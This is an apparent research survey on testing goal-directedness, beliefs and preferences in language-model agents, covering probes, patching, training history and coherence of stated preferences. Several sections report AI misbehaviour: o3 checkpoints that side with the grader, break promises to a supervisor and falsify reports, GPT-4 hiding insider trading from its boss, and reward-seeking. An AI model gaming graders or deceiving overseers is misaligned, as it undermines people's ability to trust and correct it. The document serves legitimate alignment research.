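Raghu Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes and patching in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. It received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from completely open to mazes.

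The agent chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids but was right only 67% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the agent simply favoured certain directions.

In another test, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its path. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. An assessor could test this with a form of outcome devaluation, by telling the agent that it will lose points for picking up the key. If the agent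 still moved toward the key, a learned association would explain this better than a desire for the key.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations by classifying each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear one. The reconstructed map often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

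The researchers used the decoded map to check whether wrong moves made sense given what the agent seemed to believe. For example, if the map puts the goal to the agent's left when it is really to the right, a step left is wrong on the grid but correct on the map. On average, about 58% of the wrong moves were correct on the map. This suggests that many failures came from a poor internal picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. It is hard to tell these two causes apart from behaviour alone.

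However, the decoded map accounted for fewer of the agent's moves overall than the real grid did. If the map were an accurate record of the agent's beliefs, we would expect the reverse. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 87% were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their practice of reducing a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as right by luck.

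Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans. Their decoder had to predict up to ten future moves together, so that it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, using activations from before reasoning. This is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but it is only a faint trace of a plan. The accuracy of decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think the model shifts from representing the whole grid to choosing the next move.

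The patching results don't settle whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves. The researchers took pairs of grids that required different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it when the activations were for the grid text or the token just before the answer. When both grids required the same move, copying activations never changed the agent's move in 144 attempts.

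One explanation is that the information is spread over many layers, so the unedited layers restore what the researchers changed. But copying every layer for the grid text is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read. It confirms that the grid determines the move, which an assessor could learn by changing the prompt, but not that the agent chooses its move using the particular state the probe used to reconstruct the map.

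### The belief-action gap

An agent can also have accurate beliefs and fail to act on them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-OSS-20B did this across 3,194 decisions from 200 runs on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

Their calculation needs estimates of the agent's beliefs and values. The researchers used probes to estimate the probability the agent gave to each possible situation, defined by the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make the agent's observed choices likely.

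Suppose the agent could be on either of two squares, with equal probability, and that its possible moves lead to situations with these values:

| Move | Value if it is on the first square | Value if it is on the second square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Given its uncertainty, the agent should go up. If it goes right, it loses an average of 4 − 2 = 2, which is the belief-action gap. If it knew its position, it could go up from the first square and right from the second, for an average of (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. That is 5 − 4 = 1 more than the best choice under uncertainty. The total shortfall from going right, or expected regret, is therefore 2 + 1 = 3.

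In general, let *q*(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the situation that action *a* leads to from there. The expected value of an action is

V(*a*) = Σ *q*(*s*) × *g*(*s*, *a*)

and if the agent takes action *a*, its expected regret has two parts:

belief-action gap = max V(*a′*) − V(*a*)

value of knowing the state = Σ *q*(*s*) × max *g*(*s*, *a′*) − max V(*a′*)

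Each maximum is over all available actions *a′*. The gap measures a failure to act on the available information, and the other part measures the loss from not having better information.

To see how reasoning affected the agent's moves, Okcu and colleagues compared its usual moves with those it made when they forced it to answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
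|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by over 40%, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. In states the probe had not seen in training, its best guess was within one square of the agent's true position 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% of the time afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the agent act on its information without improving its beliefs about the grid.

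The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimate of what the agent values is poor. In new situations, the estimate predicted only 29% of the moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it, while guessing would predict 25%. The researchers fitted the values separately for each condition from the agent's own moves, so the gap may have shrunk partly because moves made after reasoning were easier to fit.

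In three individual failures, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked. The agent resembles the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who knew that pressing a key achieved little but kept pressing it. But the researchers asked the question in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer then without having used it when it chose the move.

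Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, often hundreds of words before the model stated a decision. New beliefs rarely seemed to cause the earlier changes. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about its surroundings. The questions covered only nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model may have revised other beliefs, such as which route was shortest.

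### Why changing the text worked better

Okcu and colleagues tried to change the agent's decisions by editing its reasoning and its activations. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning that had led to a different move in another. The model then gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that suited the added reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt.

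The researchers could often change the model's move by adding one sentence, which claimed that another look at the grid showed the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if the move it was going to make had a probability below 0.7 at that point. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

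The activation edits had much less effect. The researchers edited activations for up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could estimate how close the model was to a decision. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for these tokens at one layer produced the intended move more often, but still in only 20.8% of cases.

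A new sentence can only work by changing activations, but every layer processes it, and later tokens can draw on it at every layer. The activation edits affected only one layer, or a few directions within it. They left the grid and the earlier reasoning in place, and the model could rebuild its original choice from these. This fits the finding by Arghal and colleagues that patching worked only across all layers at once. The results therefore do not show that only the text matters.

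The added sentence also named a move. The researchers had chosen where to edit the activations because they could tell from that place how decided the model was, which is different from what it had decided. An edit there might change how decided the model is without changing its decision. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the action, and they had no activation edit known to work on this model for comparison.

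These experiments are also relevant to whether the model forms intentions. A preference that settles halfway through the reasoning looks like a commitment. An intention should survive trivial interruptions, but the added sentence was not trivial, because it appeared in the model's own reasoning as a report of a second look at the grid. A person who seemed to remember checking a map would probably change course too. It is worrying, though, that the model often failed to check this report against the grid, which was still in the prompt.

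### Whether stated reasons and memories control actions

Language agents also store memories, plans and rules as text. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tests whether these records control an agent's final action. An agent shows causal state binding if its action changes when the decisive part of its record changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, if an agent's notes forbid it to send a message, removing the ban should affect whether it sends the message, but changing the colour of the user's car should not.

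In the main experiments, a model chose from a short list of actions, such as option A, option B, refusing or waiting. Jia fixed the correct action for each case in advance and hid it from the model. With a full record, the language model Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time. When Jia removed only the decisive item from the record, accuracy fell to 3.7%. The model's choices therefore depended on that item and not merely on the record's format or a habit of choosing certain actions.

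Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, chose correctly every time when they saw only the decisive item. Without it, they chose correctly at most 20.8% of the time. But in this test the item indicated which action to take, so a perfect score shows that the models followed it but not that they reasoned from it. They often followed it even when it belonged to a different case, GPT-5.4-mini in 96% of trials and Qwen3-max in 53%. A simple program that checked whether the item belonged to the current case reduced both figures to 3%.

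Jia also tried the method on 300 real bug reports, where six models had to find the file that needed changing. Adding a score for causal state binding improved statistical predictions of which attempts would succeed. The chance that the predictions ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one rose from 0.873 to 0.935. The score therefore carries some information about ordinary work, although the test covered only finding the right file, not fixing the bug.

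These experiments all change what a model reads. Jia makes no claim about hidden mechanisms or about whether the models are agents. The experiments count as internal only if the candidate is a language agent that includes its memory, such as the Smallville party planner. If an agent acts just as readily on a memory from someone else's case as on one from its own, it is not treating that memory as information about its own situation.

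### What carries over to larger models

The internal experiments tested GPT-OSS-20B, which is much smaller than the leading models, and only on grids, so they do not show how large the belief-action gap is in other models. Smolin and Wilder found that one degree of belief predicts more of a model's answers as models become more capable. This suggests that the gap may shrink, but they measured answers and decisions, not internal states.

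Some of the tools work on larger systems. Researchers at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. These are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a small number of active features. The largest had 34 million possible features, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude did much of the interpreting. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to talk about the bridge constantly. Chalmers regards this as progress toward a log of a system's concepts, but not yet of its attitudes. Researchers cannot tell from a feature for the bridge whether the model believes something about the bridge or wants to visit it.

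Probes and patching require a model's activations, which developers of the strongest models rarely make available to outsiders. Jia's method changes an agent's reasoning or memory, which requires only control over its text, so outsiders can use it on many closed models. But some companies hide their models' reasoning, so outsiders can edit only the memory and the prompt of those models.

Capable models also need harder tests. GPT-OSS-20B made no mistakes on open grids, so there were no wrong moves to compare with its decoded map. In more realistic work, such as a large software project, the correct map is difficult to define because nobody has a complete list of the possible states, as a researcher does for the squares of a grid.

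Another limitation is that the agent could see the whole grid. Its activations may have represented the walls only because it had just read where they were, while beliefs are most useful for tracking things that are out of sight. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding most of the squares until the agent came near them, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking toward known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, so the researchers left this version for later work. The experiment is worth repeating with the agents of late 2026, which can keep track of much longer tasks. If a probe could find a wall that the agent saw twenty moves ago and no longer had in its prompt, and if editing the activations to move that wall changed the agent's route, the state would function much more like a belief.

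## What training history shows about a system's goals

A researcher who finds a goal-like state inside a coding agent may not be able to tell which goal it represents. The goal could be to pass the tests or to write software that works, since the same code would achieve both on most tasks. Records of the agent's training can help. If many of its training tasks let broken programs pass the tests, and the agent was rewarded for passing, then the goal is more likely to be passing the tests.

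Used this way, training history is evidence of what the agent's states do now, much as a medical history is evidence of a patient's present condition. Some philosophers go further and hold that a state's history is part of what makes it a goal or a belief. Similarly, a banknote with exactly the right paper and ink is still a forgery if the central bank did not issue it. An assessor can use history as evidence without accepting this stronger view.

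### How learning gives a state its job

Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers behaviour from the cause that set the system up to behave that way. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the cold room triggers it, but the electrician's wiring explains why cold turns on the heating rather than opening the garage door. In the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, learning played the electrician's role. It connected a visual state to pecking because that state went along with red pellets, so what the state indicates helps to explain what the bird does. Dretske wanted to rule out cases where something has a meaning but the meaning doesn't help to explain its effects, as when a soprano's high note shatters a glass regardless of what the word she is singing means.

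Ruth Millikan's 1984 account of function covers evolution as well as learning. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it defective.

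Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. He follows Shea in treating natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that create functions. Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others, so parts of the network can have functions in this sense. For the whole system to have a goal, Butlin also requires that the learning be sensitive to instrumental value.

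### Swampman and identical networks

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on with his writing. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts at all. Dretske's and Millikan's accounts imply the same, because neither learning nor selection shaped Swampman's states. Functionalists such as Lewis can disagree, since those states cause everything that beliefs and desires cause in people.

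The AI version is a pair of networks with identical weights and different histories. The Q-learner in the two-step example is a simpler case. It learned values of 1 for action X, 9 for Y and 10 for Z. A programmer could type these values into a second learner that has never acted. Both learners would choose Y and would respond identically if the payoffs changed. No test of their behaviour or internals could tell them apart, but on Butlin's view only the learner that found the values by experience is pursuing a goal.

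An assessor who fully knew a system's present state would not need its training history to predict its behavior. Nobody knows a large language model that well, so its training history remains useful evidence.

Whether history also makes a state a goal is harder to settle. Historical accounts are good at explaining mistakes, such as a frog snapping at a bee. Defenders can add that a theory of belief has to fit actual believers, all of whom have histories. But it is odd to deny goals to the second learner when it would do everything the first one would for as long as both ran. In practice, the disagreement would also be brief, because if the second learner keeps learning, feedback soon begins to sustain its preference for Y, giving it a history of its own.

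Nobody is likely to come across a large Swampman network. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so no one will find a capable one by chance. An ordinary copy of a trained network is not a Swampman network, because it has those weights only as a result of the training.

### What next-word training rewards

During pretraining, a network keeps whatever helps it predict the next token, so the function of its internal states is to support prediction. But one function can include another, as keeping an animal alive includes pumping its blood. Similarly, predicting text about people who pursue goals might require working out how to achieve goals.

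Suppose a story says that Anna has locked herself out and that her neighbour keeps a spare key. Representing what Anna wants and how she could get it helps a model predict what comes next. Training could therefore favour a process that works out an action from a goal and some facts, which looks like practical reasoning.

Imitating an agent differs from working out what works in what counts as a mistake. If the author has Anna forget the key and break a window, Anna has reasoned badly, but the network does its job only if it predicts the broken window. Similarly, a network trained on the games of weak chess players does best by predicting their blunders. Pretraining rewards matching what people write, so on this kind of text it favours the imitation of agents. Published proofs and tested programs are an exception because few of their steps fail. Matching the text is then nearly the same as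 finding a step that works, so working out what works could be a real sub-function there.

Planning also requires good prediction. Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply. If it could also evaluate the conversations that would follow and choose its reply accordingly, it would be acting for the sake of later effects.

Current models rarely have a stage of pure imitation. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that developers now train models on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. He says it is unclear whether any "true base model" with little ability to reason step by step still exists.

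### What reinforcement learning on long tasks adds

A coding agent in training may read files, run tests and edit code for a long time before an automated grader scores its work. Training then strengthens the steps that led to high scores, whether or not a person would have written them. Suppose the agent has an internal state that correlates with a hidden bug, and the state comes to trigger debugging because debugging in that situation improves the score. The state then has the kind of history that Dretske described, and the reasoning that leads from bug to repair has the function of finding actions that work. An action therefore no longer counts as a success just because someone wrote it into the system.

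According to Lambert, developers run reinforcement learning across about a million environments, and on balance this stage now uses more computing power than pretraining. The model Beam, for example, was pretrained on 6,144 processors in under four weeks. It then spent four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors, making over 100 million attempts at tasks.

Lambert also describes a training method in which developers train several specialist models with reinforcement learning, then train a single student to match the specialists' choices on text that the student produces. The student becomes the final model, although it may have received no reward for completing a task. On Butlin's account, it resembles the network that copies a reinforcement learner, and he does not count that network as an agent. The student more easily counts as an agent on Millikan's account, because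 it has its habits as a result of what those habits achieved for its teachers, just as a bird has its instincts because of what they achieved for its ancestors. Millikan's account seems better here, because it would be strange if a developer could remove a system's goals by copying them into a new network.

Even a complete training history may not show which goal a system has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a reinforcement learner that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Because the coin was always on the right, its record of success fitted either goal. Language models present the same problem on a larger scale, because in most training tasks doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards lead to the same output.

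### Checkpoints that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained the checkpoints further on invented memos, news articles and other documents that described what the grader and another party preferred, with about 4,600 documents for each party's supposed preference. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have worked well, because they were made up and often implausible, and a capable model might have recognised a test.

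One set of documents might report that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users like ordinary loops. A second copy of the same checkpoint learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that contain comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

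A positive gap means the model follows the grader's taste over its users'. The two tastes had to conflict because, in earlier trials, models that learned about only one party's taste inferred that others shared it. Without the conflict, a model could have written comprehensions to please its users. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before averaging across tasks, which keeps rates near 0% or 100% from hiding a change.

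They did this for three matters of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. This required training 36 separate models for each checkpoint. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoint in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents is therefore unlikely to explain the result, because it should have widened all the gaps.

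The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

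In one run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It also included a prediction that the grader would mark the task as failed if the tests did not pass. The checkpoint then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying reports.

The late checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn approval, so approval functions like a goal in these tasks. The experiment does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Reward-seeking clearly rose on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on the other two evaluations they examined most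 closely, one of which used more realistic programming exercises.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The extra documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often.

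All the evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It found no such rise. The two results are compatible, since Olmo's training may not have favoured reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their documents to work, also warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. An assessor should not assume from one run that every model trained this way seeks reward.

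### Why some traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely enough for similar equations to describe both. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a 2026 paper on how models' strategies collapse in training, derives a rule for how the probability of an answer changes. Leaving out random variation, it has the form

change in *p* = η × *p* × *f*

where *p* is the answer's current probability, η is the learning rate and *f* reflects how much better than average that answer and related ones have scored. Because *p* appears on the right-hand side, a rare strategy gains slowly even if it works well.

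*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

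As a simplified example, suppose a model can succeed in each environment through a habit that works only in that environment, or through the general strategy of finding out what the grader checks. At the start, each habit is 10,000 times as probable as the general strategy. Training has 20 rounds, divided equally among the environments, and each round doubles the relative probability of every habit or strategy that succeeds in it.

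| Number of environments | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy relative to a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 26 |

The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others, which may not happen in real training. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The prediction is worth testing on real training runs because about a million environments are in use.

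Training can reinforce a trait because it earns reward, even if the model doesn't want reward. Similarly, eating spread because it helped animals reproduce, but a hungry animal wants food and need not have any idea of reproduction. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related goals plausible. For instance, a model that aimed to have its present behaviour reinforced would act like a reward-seeker during most of its training. An assessor can use theories of selection to decide which goals to test for, but still needs the tests to find out which of them the model has.

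### Whether a trained goal is the system's own

Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he thought nothing artificial was a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks. Even if AI systems do learn, developers choose the training and users write the prompts, so perhaps the goals belong to those people rather than to the system.

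In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its fictional boss, though nobody had told it to lie. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the model got its role and objective from the prompt and its patterns of deceit from training text. He compares it to someone reading out a misleading script that another person wrote. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had developed a deceptive strategy independently, and he calls this mistake emergence misattribution.

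Shkolnikov is right that the experiment doesn't show where the strategy came from. But a goal can come from outside and still belong to the system that has it, and his definition of deceit allows for an objective that someone else provides. Evolution gave people hunger, for example, but their hunger is still their own. Evolution has no intentions that could compete with ours, whereas a developer does. But parents have such intentions too, and a woman whose parents taught her to value honesty still values it herself.

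Unlike the script reader, who has nothing more to say when the script ends, the honest woman can apply her value to a dilemma her parents never imagined. An assessor can look for the same difference in an AI system. A goal that disappears when someone deletes a line of the prompt belongs at most to the model and prompt together. A trained goal that guides behaviour under many prompts, including in situations its developers did not foresee, is much more plausibly the model's own.

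The o3 checkpoints are a useful case because the grader's supposed wishes conflicted with those of the company's leadership. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it was not doing what it believed its developers wanted. The developers caused this tendency by building the training process, and they may be responsible for it, but that doesn't make the goal theirs.

A trained goal can pass the test of unfamiliar situations and still fall short of stricter standards. One is ownership in the sense required for full responsibility. If a surgeon implanted new values in a patient overnight, the patient might not be fully responsible for acting on them the next morning, even though she would really want what they led her to seek. Another is Butlin's condition that desires must be able to adjust to one another.

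### What to ask a developer for

The most useful records are the checkpoints themselves, because an assessor can run new tests on them. One should come from just before reinforcement learning, because the result depends heavily on which strategies are already common at that point, as the example with 20 rounds illustrates. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a forum post from the research group Geodesic, describes such "rich-get-richer" effects. Several more checkpoints should come from during the run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that agents in a grid world improved in sudden jumps as their policies became more complex. An assessor with only the first and last checkpoints could not tell when a goal appeared or what the developer was rewarding at the time.

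An assessor also needs descriptions of the training environments and graders, including any known ways of scoring well without doing the task. For a coding agent, examples of broken programs that earned high scores would be especially useful. The developer should say what order it used different objectives in and whether it mixed them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that alternating objectives can produce a general strategy, separate policies for separate situations or repeated switching between strategies. If a model has learned separate policies, a test in one setting may reveal little about its goals in another.

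The records should list any other models that wrote training data or served as teachers. A student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from its output, though not always accurately. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher that preferred vermilion eventually shifted more toward red and scarlet than toward vermilion. The assessor should therefore ask for the teachers' training records as well. The assessor should also find out whether the released system still learns.

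Without such records, an assessor can still draw some conclusions from how well a system performs. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, discusses a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues about agents that can observe their whole environment and do not choose at random. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good model of what its actions lead to, however its developers built it. This does not reveal which goals the agent prefers, because an agent that can achieve every goal in the family would pass whichever of them it preferred.

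## Testing for rational agency

An assessor needs separate tests for the two kinds of rational agency, coherent choice and self-government by reasons. A navigation app that always picks the fastest route chooses coherently, but it cannot evaluate whether its user has good reason to hurry.

### What coherent choice requires

Decision theorists define coherence by axioms, which are conditions that an agent's preferences must meet. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows from four of them:

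- Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

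According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone could assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers writing a poem to debugging a program, and debugging to filling in forms. We can give the poem a utility of 1 and the forms a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between debugging for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the poem and a 30% chance of the forms, debugging has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size of a temperature scale.

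The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it calculated utilities, not that it does so. It also does not show that an agent ought to meet the conditions. That needs a further argument, and the best-known one for transitivity is the money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash.

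| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then has | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | 10 |
| Swap A for C | It prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| Swap C for B | It prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| Swap B for A | It prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent ends up where it started but 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. An agent that foresees this could refuse the first offer, so a preference cycle makes losses possible but not certain. The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines as a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

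Money pumps are less of a threat to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose a model has no preference between the poem and the debugging. If it is indifferent, adding a small bonus to either task should make it prefer that task. If it still has no preference whichever task gets the bonus, its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent can avoid losses by never accepting an option that it likes less than one it has already given up.

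### Why coherence alone shows little

The agent in the table is incoherent only if its starting A and its final A count as the same outcome. If the final outcome is "A after three trades", the agent may enjoy trading enough to pay 3 for it. When outcomes are described this finely, any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. MacDermott and colleagues' measure had the same problem with the "goal" of doing exactly what the system does.

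An assessor should decide before the test which differences between outcomes count, so that it is possible for the system to fail. Coherence is then a real finding, but a modest one. A website that sorts hotels by price also ranks them coherently, and that doesn't show that it cares about money.

### Language models' stated preferences

In the best-known test of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it preferred. The researchers generally asked each question ten times and presented the pair in both orders, which gave them the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

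They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

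More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

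Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

### Whether the preferences survive a change of wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly when the questions contained typing errors, used different labels or were in other languages. They did not test letting a model decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral answer, it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

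This does not show that the forced answers were random, since they formed a ranking. Perhaps the model has a slight leaning that it shows only when forced to choose, or perhaps training has taught it to call all lives equal. But a slight leaning is very different from a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one. Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions, varying only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

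Researchers also disagree about models that keep answering "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because their utilities predict choices much better when they average over both orders. But averaging would help either way, since it cancels any fixed bias toward one letter. According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a model whose chosen outcome changes with the order is responding to the form of the question and not expressing a preference. Adding a small bonus to one outcome could help decide between these views, because an indifferent model should choose the outcome with the bonus, while a model with a mere habit will keep answering "A".

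### One ranking or several?

A model that sometimes contradicts itself might have a single ranking and apply it carelessly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in a driverless-car dilemma, 50 cities and 50 radioactive isotopes. If carelessness were the only problem, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than random error could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

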